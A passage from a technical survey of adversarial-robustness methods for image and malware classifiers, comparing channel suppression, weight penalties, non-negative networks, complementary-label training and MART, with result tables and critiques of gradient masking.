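The penalty therefore improved the network's warning that an answer might be wrong, but did not correct the answer. A misclassified image counts against robust accuracy whatever its vacuity. The warning is still useful if a system can reject an image or pass it to a person. In a test on unaltered images, with one training image for each of 100 classes, Pandey and colleagues raised accuracy from roughly 50% to above 90% by keeping only predictions whose vacuity was at most 0.6.

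An attacker can also try to avoid the high vacuity that serves as a warning. FGSM does not try to keep vacuity low, but an adaptive attack could raise the evidence for one wrong class as far as possible, which would both change the predicted class and lower the vacuity.

A network's confidence can match its accuracy even when the network is of little use. When the penalty had a weight of 1, an evidential network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 34.3%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was only 1.6 points because it gave nearly uniform probabilities for many images.

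Accuracy collapsed because images with almost no evidence for any class have almost no effect on training. With exponential evidence, the gradient for the true class's raw output is

∂L/∂zₜ = (1/S − 1/αₜ)(αₜ − 1)

The last factor is the evidence itself, so the gradient approaches zero as the evidence does. With 100 classes and evidence of 0.01 for each, the gradient is about −0.01, compared with −0.99 for an ordinary softmax network that gives all 100 classes the same probability. If most of an image's evidence supports wrong classes, the penalty removes that evidence, and the image's correct label can then hardly change the network.

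The same problem made adversarial training sensitive to the penalty's weight. Pandey and colleagues trained evidential networks on FGSM examples with a perturbation limit of 0.05, using penalty weights of 0.1 and 1, and the networks performed poorly on adversarial test images. Adding the term −ν·zₜ whenever zₜ is negative largely fixed this. Its gradient is −ν, so training pushes the true class's zₜ up at nearly full strength when there is almost no evidence. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the term raised accuracy from 34.3% to about 70% at a penalty weight of 1, although calibration error rose to 26.4 points because the network was underconfident.

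The remedy rewards the true class, which suggests that penalising wrong classes was not enough alone. Training and testing both used FGSM, so the recovery is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

### Which channels adversarial images activate

A channel is the map of one filter's responses across an image. The final layer of a typical classifier averages each channel over the image and multiplies the average by a weight for each class. A channel with a positive weight for "cat" therefore supports that class, and one with a negative weight counts against it.

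*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) compared how clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images activate the 512 channels just before the final layer of a ResNet-18. In an ordinarily trained network, adversarial images produced larger activations overall. They often activated channels that clean images of the same class rarely did, and they weakened the channels that clean images usually activated. Adversarial training removed most of the difference in size and made the two patterns more alike, but adversarial images still activated many of the rarely used channels.

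Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, sorted the channels by their final-layer weights for the true class. In the ordinary network, adversarial images mainly increased activation in channels with negative weights, which count against the true class. Adversarial training reduced this effect, but around 150 of these channels were still much more active on adversarial images than on clean ones. For cars, the most active channels tended to be those that supported "car" most strongly, and accuracy under 20-step PGD was 69.0%. For cats, activation matched weight poorly, and accuracy was 16.7%.

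Some of these correlations arise because an attack that lowers the true class's logit has to weaken channels with positive weights or strengthen channels with negative ones. The correlations don't establish that suppressing a channel in advance would stop the attack, since the attacker may be able to use another channel.

### Channel-wise Activation Suppressing

The method of Bai and colleagues, called CAS, adds a small auxiliary classifier to an internal layer. It works in four steps:

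1. Average each channel over the image.
2. Pass the averages through one linear layer to predict the class.
3. Multiply each channel by the linear layer's weight for the true class during training, or for the predicted class at test time.
4. Send the adjusted channels through the rest of the network.

Training lowers the cross-entropy of both the auxiliary classifier and the final output on adversarial examples. Suppose three channels have values of 4, 1 and 2, and the auxiliary weights for "cat" are 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Multiplying each value by its weight gives 3.6, 0.1 and −1.0. The second channel almost disappears, but the third changes sign and keeps half its size. CAS therefore doesn't reliably reduce channels with negative weights for a class to near zero.

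Using the predicted class at test time is a greater weakness. If an attack makes the auxiliary classifier predict "dog", the network strengthens the channels that support "dog". Bai and colleagues argued that the auxiliary classifier was robust, and attacked the network using a combination of the auxiliary and final classifiers' losses.

The table shows their results at the end of training, with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES. The Carlini–Wagner attack in this test uses PGD to optimise a margin, with the same limit of 8/255 as the other attacks.

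| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.27% | 60.46% | 46.50% | 48.97% | 41.90% |
| Adversarial training with CAS | 86.79% | 61.23% | 48.88% | 53.33% | 44.74% |
| TRADES | 83.50% | 63.68% | 52.80% | 50.90% | 47.46% |
| TRADES with CAS | 85.83% | 65.21% | 55.99% | 67.17% | 48.38% |

With TRADES, CAS appears to raise accuracy by 16 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack but raises it by less than one point under AutoAttack. The many-step Carlini–Wagner attack also did less damage than a single FGSM step, which is a sign of gradient masking. The AutoAttack result suggests that Carlini–Wagner failed to find many of the adversarial examples, although Bai and colleagues attribute the high Carlini–Wagner score to larger margins between classes.

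Measured at the best checkpoint rather than the last, CAS improved AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points with ordinary adversarial training and by 0.1 points with TRADES. Bai and colleagues still regard the gains as real. They also found that adding the auxiliary classifier without multiplying the channels lowered accuracy under PGD from 46.50% to 44.20%, so any benefit comes from the multiplication.

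### An adaptive retest of CAS

Yan and colleagues gave the attacker a choice of how much to concentrate on the auxiliary classifiers. The attack maximises

L = [ L_final + β · L_aux ] / (1 + β)

where L_final is the cross-entropy of the final output and L_aux is the average cross-entropy of the auxiliary classifiers. At β = 0 the attack ignores the auxiliary classifiers, and as β grows it ignores the final output. Bai and colleagues had attacked with the value of β they used in training. Yan and colleagues tried seven values, as well as attacking each auxiliary classifier separately, and reported the lowest accuracy.

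With β = 0, a CAS network had 88.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD, higher than its 86.73% on clean images. Attacking only the first auxiliary classifier reduced its accuracy to 45.29%. The plain adversarially trained network had 46.62%, so CAS made the network slightly less robust.

The way CAS chooses its multipliers probably explains the large difference. During training, the multipliers always come from the true class, so later layers can learn to identify the class from the multipliers. At test time, the network uses the multipliers of the class with the highest auxiliary score. Choosing that class is a discrete step, so the gradient of the final output doesn't show an attacker how to change the choice. An attacker can avoid this problem by attacking the auxiliary classifier directly.

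The two groups' AutoAttack results conflict. Bai and colleagues measured a gain of 2.8 points at the end of training, while Yan and colleagues measured a loss of 1.3 points using two of AutoAttack's attacks on 2,000 images. The exact effect remains uncertain because the networks also differed and Yan and colleagues had a competing method. But their retest does show that the large gains under PGD and Carlini–Wagner depend on which output the attack targets.

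### CIFS

Yan and colleagues' own method, Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), also uses an auxiliary classifier, which they call a probe. But CIFS never gives a channel a negative multiplier, and it takes the probe's two most likely classes into account.

CIFS adds the logits of those two classes and computes how fast the sum changes as each channel increases. This rate is the channel's relevance. A function then turns relevance into a multiplier. For relevances of 2, 0 and −1, a steep sigmoid gives approximately 1, 0.5 and 0, so it keeps channels with clearly positive relevance and suppresses those with clearly negative relevance. A softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, which concentrates the signal in the most relevant channel. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy was 46.64% without CIFS, 49.87% with the sigmoid and 51.23% with the softmax.

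During training, CIFS replaces the probe's top guess with the true class. At test time it has to use the probe's top two guesses, and including the second makes it less dependent on the first. Under 20-step PGD, a plain adversarially trained network ranked the true class first for 46.62% of images and in the top two for 71.71%. CIFS can therefore keep channels that support the true class even when the top guess is wrong. When an attack targeted only the probes, CIFS with two guesses had a probe accuracy of 48.72% and a final accuracy of 54.96%. With one guess, both were 47.24%, so the final output was no more accurate than the probe.

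A drawback of using two guesses is that a channel has zero relevance if it raises one guess's logit by as much as it lowers the other's, even though it helps to distinguish the two classes. CIFS favours channels that both classes share and relies on later layers to separate them. Using three guesses lowered accuracy from 51.23% to 49.91%.

The table compares the methods in Yan and colleagues' tests. They chose the most damaging β for the PGD columns. The AutoAttack column uses their reduced version of that attack.

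| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack, two attacks | PGD, 100 steps, best point in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.56% | 46.62% | 44.72% | 44.00% | 49.47% |
| CAS | 86.73% | 45.29% | 43.22% | 42.70% | 45.69% |
| CIFS | 83.86% | 51.23% | 48.70% | 46.20% | 49.76% |

CIFS beat plain adversarial training by 4 points under 100-step PGD at the end of training, but by only 0.3 points when each network was taken at its best point in training. With WideResNet-28-10, a larger network, CIFS reached 52.03% at its best point, compared with 54.17% for plain adversarial training. The plain networks lost robustness late in training because they overfitted to the training examples, while the CIFS networks mostly kept theirs, so saving the plain network at its best point would give about the same benefit.

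The effect of CIFS also depended on the kind of adversarial training. It raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 45.35% to 49.52% when training began with weaker adversarial examples, but reduced it from 48.83% to 43.65% when training used TRADES. Yan and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully explain why adjusting the channels helps.

A follow-up, *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023), scales individual activations instead of multiplying a whole channel by the same number. The network can then suppress part of a channel, but an attacker who can change the scaling can still exploit it.

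### Spreading out the final layer's weights

Penalising the weights removes the need to guess the class at test time, because the same weights apply to every image. Xu, Li and Yang (2020), in *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer*, penalised the arrangement of the final layer's weights. Ignoring constant terms, the logit of class k is the dot product of a weight vector wₖ and the feature vector f. To change the answer from class i to class j, an attacker has to move f across the boundary where the two logits are equal.

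Xu and colleagues argue that this is hardest when the weight vectors point as far away from one another as possible. They prove that K vectors of length s achieve this when every pair satisfies

wᵢ · wⱼ = −s² / (K − 1)

With three classes in two dimensions, the vectors are 120° apart. In this arrangement, evidence for one class automatically counts against the others. Moving the features in the direction of wᵢ raises logit i and lowers each of the other logits by 1/(K − 1) as much. The training loss is

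L = L_CE + λ · ‖WWᵀ − Σ‖

Here L_CE is cross-entropy, W contains the weight vectors, and WWᵀ contains all their dot products. Σ contains the desired dot products, which are s² on the diagonal and −s²/(K − 1) elsewhere. The main tests used λ = 100 and s = 0.1.

The geometry can explain only a small gain when there are many classes. The ideal angle between weight vectors is 96.4° for ten classes and 90.6° for a hundred, which is only slightly wider than a right angle. The argument also concerns how much the features must change to fool the classifier. It doesn't limit how far a small change to the pixels can move those features, so the layers before the final one can still make the classifier easy to fool.

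Xu and colleagues also replaced ReLU, the usual activation before the final layer, with tanh. ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They reasoned that with ReLU a network could lower its loss by making feature vectors longer without improving their angles. Tanh keeps every feature between −1 and 1.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
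|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 with weight penalty | 94.10% | 78.40% | 79.92% | 83.42% |
| Small network with weight penalty | 81.43% | 57.11% | 59.11% | 59.11% |
| Small network with adversarial training | 68.81% | 21.36% | 24.68% | 10.91% |

DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image that crosses a decision boundary. DeepFool and PGD were limited to changes of 8/255 per pixel, and Carlini–Wagner was limited to a total change of Euclidean size 1.

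The 78.40% figure is much more likely to result from gradient masking than from real robustness, since it would beat the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 73.71%, without any adversarial training. Tanh is an obvious possible cause, because its slope is close to zero when its output is near −1 or 1. Once its input exceeds about 9, the computer rounds the output to exactly 1, and the gradient through that feature becomes zero.

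Because the small weights keep cross-entropy well above zero, training keeps pushing the features towards the limits of tanh. WideResNet-34-10 has 640 features before its final layer, so tanh limits the feature vector's length to √640, or 25.3. With weight vectors of length 0.1 in the ideal arrangement, the highest possible probability for the true class is about 65%. If the features line up with the true class's weight vector, all the wrong classes have equal logits, which can misdirect an attack on cross-entropy.

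Xu and colleagues included the attack that Tramèr and colleagues had designed against the defence that gives each class a fixed point. The small network with the weight penalty had 64.88% accuracy under this attack, more than under PGD. But the defence that the attack was designed to break still had 25.96% accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to below 0.5% on a different network. The attack is therefore a poor test of the new method. Square Attack or an attack that bypasses tanh would be more informative.

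### Networks that can't use evidence against a class

The methods above try to reduce support for wrong classes but still let the network use evidence against a class. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) prevented the network from using such evidence. They focused mainly on detecting malware and spam, where an attacker wants only one kind of mistake. A spammer wants a filter to accept spam, but nobody benefits from making a legitimate message look like spam.

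Their simplest classifier gives each feature x a weight w that can't be negative. It classifies a message as spam if

w · x ≥ |b|

where |b| is a threshold learned during training. In a spam filter, each feature is 1 if a particular word appears and 0 if it doesn't. Adding a word can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it.

Suppose an ordinary filter blocks messages that score above 1, and gives "winner" a weight of 2, "prize" 1.5, and "meeting" and "agenda" −1.5 each. A message containing the first two words scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds the other two, the score falls to 0.5 and the message gets through. A non-negative filter would give "meeting" and "agenda" weights of zero, so the score would stay at 3.5 and the spammer would have to remove both "winner" and "prize".

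Fleshman and colleagues forbade negative weights, which reverses the idea of learning from negatives. An ordinary digit classifier can use a loop as evidence against 5, and negative labels can strengthen such evidence. But each negative weight also lets an attacker lower a class's score by adding a feature. Forbidding negative weights removes that line of attack but gives up useful information.

For a network with several layers, the guarantee requires that all weights be non-negative and that activation functions never decrease as their inputs rise. If an earlier layer can have negative weights, adding something to the input can weaken a feature that the final layer uses as evidence of spam.

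Fleshman and colleagues assumed in their tests that the attacker knew everything about the model but could only add features. They added words to spam emails and bytes to an unused section of malicious programs.

| Detector | Ordinary accuracy without attack | Non-negative accuracy without attack | Attacks that evaded ordinary detector | Attacks that evaded non-negative detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
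| MalConv, a neural network for malware | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Malware detector based on byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 data | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 data | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

Evading the ordinary spam filters took only seven added words on the 2006 data and four on the 2007 data. Unlike most robustness figures, the zeros don't depend on how well an attack searches, because adding a feature can't lower the score.

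The few attacks that succeeded against the non-negative MalConv did so by unintentionally removing a feature, which the guarantee does not cover. MalConv fills the space after a short file with a special padding value, which the network had learned to treat as slightly suspicious. The section the attacker added replaced some of this padding. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the padding to have no effect.

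Accuracy fell by almost 14 points on the 2006 spam data. Most of the malware detectors' losses came from missing malicious files, because the detectors could no longer use signs that a file was harmless. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites or compresses a program, or removes suspicious words.

### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to photographs

An attacker can darken a pixel as easily as brighten it, so an attack on an image can remove features as well as add them. Fleshman and colleagues showed both with a classifier for the digits 0 and 1. To make an ordinary network classify a 1 as a 0, the attack added a faint round shape. With a non-negative network, the attack had to erase part of the 1. This change was easier to see in their example, but the attack still succeeded.

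Another problem, when there are many classes, is that requiring non-negative final-layer weights does not limit what a softmax classifier can express at that layer. Adding the same vector c to every class's weights raises every logit by the same amount, c · f, so the probabilities stay the same, and a large enough c makes all the weights non-negative.

Fleshman and colleagues replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class and rescaled the outputs to sum to one. They trained each network normally, then retrained it with only the final fully connected layers restricted to non-negative weights. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

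The networks did resist attacks that had to produce a chosen wrong class with high confidence. Neither FGSM nor a basic iterative attack could give the chosen class a probability above about 30% on CIFAR-10, or above about 2% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Separate outputs help because raising the score for "dog" no longer automatically lowers the score for "cat", so the attack also has to remove evidence for "cat" to make the network confident in "dog".

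But an attacker doesn't need high confidence to cause a mistake. The non-negative networks were easier to fool than ordinary ones when errors at any confidence level counted. By that measure, on CIFAR-100, FGSM made them predict the attacker's chosen wrong class for 93% of images, and the iterative attack did so for 99%.

Low confidence could still be a warning, as vacuity is in an evidential network. Fleshman and colleagues calculated that rejecting every CIFAR-10 prediction made with 40% confidence or less would lower accuracy on clean images by only 1.2 points. Rejecting them would also catch the two attacks they tested, but they report that PGD and Carlini–Wagner defeat the multi-class version.

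## Negative labels inside adversarial training

Researchers have combined negative-label losses with adversarial training because the losses alone don't search for adversarial examples. This is difficult when an image has only a negative label, because the search works best when the true class is known. If the image has a true label, a negative term is optional and is useful only if it improves on adversarial training alone. Guided complement entropy barely did, changing accuracy under PGD by at most 0.23 points.

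### Training with only negative labels

*Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) deals with datasets in which each image has one correct negative label, chosen at random. The obvious approach puts a complementary-label loss into the min-max formula, so the attack maximises this loss and training minimises it. The researchers tried seven such losses, including the unbiased estimator and −log(1 − pₖ). None of the seven resulting networks exceeded 13% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, all seven had about 19.6% accuracy with or without an attack, which suggests they gave every image the same answer.

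A simple two-stage method did much better. It first trains an ordinary classifier on the negative labels for 50 passes and uses that classifier to guess the true label of every training image. It then trains a new network on the guessed labels with standard adversarial training. This network had 38.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 43.5% for a network adversarially trained on true labels.

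### Why the attack needs the true class

An attack that maximises the complementary loss, −log(1 − pₖ), raises the probability of the class named by the negative label. The added probability can come from any other class. Suppose a network gives an image's true class a probability of 0.4, the named class 0.1 and a third class 0.5, and the attack changes these to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The complementary loss rises from 0.11 to 0.43, but cross-entropy on the true class falls from 0.92 to 0.80, so the altered image is easier for the network than the original.

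Early in training, the attack has almost no information about which class to target. If all ten classes are equally probable, it lowers the other nine logits equally, so the true class receives only a ninth of the total reduction.

The unbiased estimator has the same problem, although on average it equals the ordinary loss. For negative label k, an attack on this estimator pushes the logits in these directions:

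- the named class's logit up by K − 2 + pₖ
- every other logit zⱼ down by 1 − pⱼ

With ten classes, the push on the named class is more than eight, and the push on the true class is at most one. Averaging the pushes over all nine possible negative labels gives p − y, the direction of an ordinary attack. But the attack has to choose one altered image using one label, and averaging over the other eight would require the true class. *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* proves that adversarial training with negative labels is equivalent to ordinary adversarial training if the attack maximises the average over all possible negative labels, but not if each image has only one.

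To test this account, the researchers attacked a single network, trained on true labels, with several different losses, which isolated the effect of the loss. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, attacks on a complementary loss produced images that differed more from those of an ordinary attack and lowered the true class's probability less.

Training on such images was also unstable. The gradients from different images in a batch pointed in such different directions that they largely cancelled out, and the gradient nearly vanished by the time it reached the first layer.

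### A growing limit and guessed labels

The researchers' remedy begins with ordinary training on negative labels and changes gradually into adversarial training on guessed true labels. After some passes without attacks, each further pass works as follows:

1. Set the perturbation limit. It grows from zero to its full size along a smooth curve, reaching about 2% of full size a tenth of the way through the schedule and 50% halfway through. The attack's step size grows in proportion.
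2. Update a running average of the network's predictions for each image, with 90% of the weight on the old average. Set the named class to zero and take the most probable remaining class as the guessed label g.
3. Run PGD to maximise the loss below, then update the network to lower the same loss on the altered image.

The loss is

L = −(K − 1) · log( p_g + γR )

where R is the total probability of all classes except the guessed one and the one the negative label rules out. The weight γ falls steadily from 1 to 0. At γ = 1, the sum in brackets is 1 − pₖ, so this is the negative-label loss multiplied by K − 1. At γ = 0, it is cross-entropy on the guessed label, with the same multiplier. The attack therefore acquires a definite class to attack as the guesses improve.

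The small initial limit matters because the network needs to learn the classes before strong attacks begin. On KMNIST, after ten passes, 90% of the guesses were correct when the limit took 50 passes to reach full size, compared with 13% when it took ten.

The tests on MNIST and KMNIST used a small network and a perturbation limit of 0.3. Those on CIFAR-10 and SVHN used ResNet-18 and a limit of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, and the "direct" column shows the best of the seven losses on each dataset.

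| Dataset | PGD, true labels | PGD, gradual | AutoAttack, true labels | AutoAttack, direct | AutoAttack, two-stage | AutoAttack, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% | 97.7% | 92.5% | 85.4% | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| KMNIST | 90.0% | 85.9% | 70.6% | 22.0% | 64.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 12.9% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| SVHN | 53.9% | 54.6% | 47.1% | 19.7% | 47.3% | 47.5% |

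The gradual method comes close to training on true labels, and the two-stage method already achieves most of that improvement. The two methods differ by 4.2 points on KMNIST, 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and less than half a point on the others. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains a weakness, at 65.9% compared with 78.1% for true labels.

On KMNIST, the growing limit improved accuracy under AutoAttack more than the guessed labels did. With one of the direct losses, accuracy was 18.8% with neither, 62.2% with the growing limit alone, 39.7% with the guessed labels alone, and 68.8% with both. Results with the guessed labels alone varied widely between runs. On CIFAR-10, the growing limit alone helped only a little, and the guessed labels were essential.

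Negative labels make it possible to guess the true labels well, and ordinary adversarial training on those guesses produces the robustness. Results on CIFAR-10 support this. With several negative labels per image, the two-stage method reached 43.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as training on true labels and a point above the gradual method. Newer complementary-label methods would give the two-stage method much better guesses to start from, but labels from real annotators contain mistakes and would probably make the guesses worse.

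### MART: the strongest rival as a negative label

When the true labels are available, training can choose the most useful negative label for each image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) does this as part of misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART).

Wang and colleagues observed that a network misclassifies some training images even before an attack. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, these made up 13% of the training set. Leaving them unaltered during adversarial training greatly reduced robustness to PGD, whereas leaving the same number of correctly classified images unaltered had little effect. Adding a penalty to the loss on the misclassified images improved robustness, but the strength of the attack used on them hardly mattered. The researchers therefore concentrated on the training loss.

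For one image, the MART loss is

L = −log p̂ₜ − log(1 − p̂ᵣ) + λ · (1 − pₜ) · KL(p ‖ p̂)

The probabilities p are for the unaltered image, and p̂ are for its adversarial version. Class t is the true class, and r is the wrong class with the highest probability on the adversarial version. The KL term measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Its weight, 1 − pₜ, is largest for images the network gets wrong without an attack.

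The second term, which Wang and colleagues call a margin term, is the negative-label loss −log(1 − pₖ) with k = r. If an attack makes a picture of a cat look most like a dog, this term trains the classifier with the label "not a dog". Choosing the strongest rival avoids the tiny gradients that random negative labels often give.

Suppose the adversarial version has probabilities of 0.4 for the true class, 0.5 for the strongest rival and 0.1 for a third class. The gradients with respect to the logits are then

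| Loss term | True class | Strongest rival | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Margin term | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Sum | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The margin term always doubles the push on the strongest rival's logit. It also raises the true class's logit, as cross-entropy already does. With two classes, 1 − p̂ᵣ equals p̂ₜ, so the margin term is a second copy of cross-entropy. With more classes, it is nearly a copy whenever the rival has most of the probability assigned to wrong classes. This is probably common on adversarial images, because attacks tend to raise the probability of one wrong class in particular.

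To isolate the margin term, Wang and colleagues removed it from the loss and kept the rest of MART. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was substantially lower throughout training. They show this result only as a curve and used no stronger attack, so how much true robustness the term adds is unclear. Removing it also gives the KL term more relative weight, which could itself lower accuracy. However, MART's accuracy under PGD changed little over a wide range of λ, the weight on the KL term, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. A comparison with doubled cross-entropy would show whether singling out a rival class matters or extra weight on the classification loss is enough.

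### MART under stronger attacks

In the original tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, MART had 55.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.6% for adversarial training and 50.3% for TRADES. Wang and colleagues argued that gradient masking did not cause this gain, because PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, white-box attacks lowered it more than transfer attacks, and the black-box attack SPSA lowered it no more than PGD.

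Several groups later compared the three methods using stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, all at a limit of 8/255:

- Ma and colleagues tested wide networks, most of them published by the methods' inventors. The adversarial training model in the table is one that stopped training early to avoid overfitting.
- Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained WideResNet-34-10 networks.
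- Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks.
- Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with and without 500,000 extra images. They replaced AutoAttack with a similar set of attacks.

| Networks | PGD, adversarial training | PGD, TRADES | PGD, MART | Strong attacks, adversarial training | Strong attacks, TRADES | Strong attacks, MART |
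|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly published wide networks | 55.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.3% | 56.3% | 58.1% | 51.9% | 53.1% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 44.4% | 48.4% | 48.9% | 42.1% | 45.4% | 43.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra images | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 58.4% | 59.5% | 58.3% |

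Under strong attacks, MART beats plain adversarial training in two of the five comparisons and loses in three, with every difference under two points. It never clearly beats TRADES, which also compares outputs for clean and adversarial images but has no negative-label term. The eight-point gain over adversarial training in the original paper was therefore mostly due to the attack used in its evaluation.

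Gowal and colleagues concluded that MART tends to cause moderate gradient masking. In their most extreme case, a very large MART network had 71.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 60.6% under the stronger set of attacks. In tests by Fakorede and colleagues, MART had 58.9% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 61.1% for plain adversarial training. SPSA did less damage than PGD to both networks, so the warning sign that Wang and colleagues checked for was absent. However, MART was more accurate than plain adversarial training under PGD and less accurate under SPSA.

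### Margins and separate yes-or-no outputs

To find the reason, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) measured margins on adversarial training images in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. Plain adversarial training produced one group of images with large margins and another with margins near zero. MART and similar methods, which concentrate on difficult images, produced only the group near zero. These methods lowered the margins of the easy images without raising those of the difficult ones.

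MART's small margins are odd because its loss includes a margin term. Kanai and colleagues attribute small margins to the low weight on easy images. That is a good explanation for methods that reweight cross-entropy itself, but it fits MART less well, because MART reduces only the KL term for easy images. Small margins are also harmless if the logits change correspondingly slowly with the pixels.

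Their alternative penalises every wrong class separately. The one-vs-the-rest loss replaces softmax with a yes-or-no output for each class, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and adds the losses:

L = −log σ(zₜ) − Σ log(1 − σ(zⱼ))

The sum covers the wrong classes, and each term has the form of a negative-label loss, so the image gets a negative label for every wrong class. Lowering one wrong output no longer raises the others, because the outputs don't have to sum to one. If all ten logits are zero, the gradient on every wrong logit is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for cross-entropy.

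Kanai and colleagues use this one-vs-the-rest loss only for images with small margins and keep cross-entropy for the others. They prove that, in a simplified problem where training changes the logits directly, the one-vs-the-rest loss eventually produces margins twice as large as those from cross-entropy, whatever weight either loss has. Their experiments are better evidence of robustness, since larger margins alone don't guarantee it. The method beat both plain adversarial training and MART under AutoAttack, and combining it with TRADES worked best.

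This result supports pushing strongly against wrong classes, but it doesn't show that the negative terms alone caused the effect, because the loss also changes the push on the true class and the method applies the loss only to selected images.

### Pushing away adversarial negatives

MART takes its negative label from the image under attack. Zhou and colleagues instead use altered images from other classes. They argue that a robust network should keep the features of images from different classes far apart, which they call exclusion, and the features of an image and its adversarial version close together, which they call alignment.

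For exclusion, the method pairs each training image with an adversarial negative. If the training image is a cat, the method takes a picture of another class, such as a dog, and runs ten steps of targeted PGD until the network mistakes it for a cat. If the network then gives both images the same class h, the loss gains a penalty

√( p_h · p′_h )

where p is the prediction for the cat and p′ the prediction for the altered dog. Training treats p as a constant, so the penalty moves only the dog. This avoids pushing the cat out of its own class. In effect, the altered dog gets the negative label "not a cat".

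The penalty makes limited use of that label. When p_h is close to one, the penalty's gradient on the cat logit for the dog image is about ½ · √p′_h · (1 − p′_h). This is 0.18 when p′_h is 0.5 but only 0.005 when p′_h is 0.99, so the gradient nearly vanishes when the attack is most successful. At p′_h = 0.99, −log(1 − p′_h) would give a gradient of 0.99. The penalty also doesn't use the image's known dog label, which ordinary adversarial training would use.

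For alignment, the method multiplies each feature by its final-layer weight for one class, which is the true class during training and the predicted class at test time. Zhou and colleagues call this reverse attention. It resembles CAS, the channel-suppressing method that seemed strong until it was tested with an attack on its auxiliary classifier.

They added both parts to three kinds of adversarial training. Their adaptive attack also targets the prediction that the network makes before the multiplication.

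| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.9% | 44.4% | 42.1% | n/a |
| Adversarial training with both parts | 85.1% | 89.0% | 59.2% | 54.4% |
| TRADES | 78.9% | 48.4% | 45.4% | n/a |
| TRADES with both parts | 81.7% | 83.0% | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| MART | 79.0% | 48.9% | 43.9% | n/a |
| MART with both parts | 84.9% | 88.6% | 59.6% | 57.0% |

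All three modified networks were more accurate under PGD than on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an effective attack should not raise accuracy, but PGD corrected some of the networks' mistakes. Two of the three AutoAttack figures are also too high, because adaptive PGD reduced accuracy further. On CIFAR-100, all three are too high for the same reason.

Based on the AutoAttack figures of about 59%, Zhou and colleagues say their ResNet-18 networks outperform leading ones of the same design. Their tests on larger networks give a better estimate of the benefit. Under an adaptive version of AutoAttack, adding both parts to TRADES raised accuracy from 51.1% to 51.9% on WideResNet-28-10 and from 50.8% to 52.0% on WideResNet-34-10.

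Adding reverse attention to trained networks without retraining them raised accuracy under PGD by 18 to 31 points. Since the class predicted before the multiplication nearly always matches the final one, images that fool the original network probably fool the modified one too. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from gradient masking.

Adding the negative term to TRADES by itself raised accuracy from 48.4% to 54.2% under PGD, but only from 47.6% to 49.8% under a Carlini–Wagner attack. When reverse attention was already present, the negative term added 0.1 points under PGD and 0.2 under Carlini–Wagner. The targeted attack on the negatives also contributed little. At the best point in training, accuracy under PGD was 63.1% with adversarial negatives and 62.6% with unaltered images chosen at random from other classes. Training took 9.3 hours with the adversarial negatives and 6.9 hours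 with the unaltered images.

### Widening the gap to every wrong class

Fakorede and colleagues regularise all the output probabilities on the adversarial image. Their measure resembles a standard deviation, except that it measures distance from the true class's probability instead of from the average:

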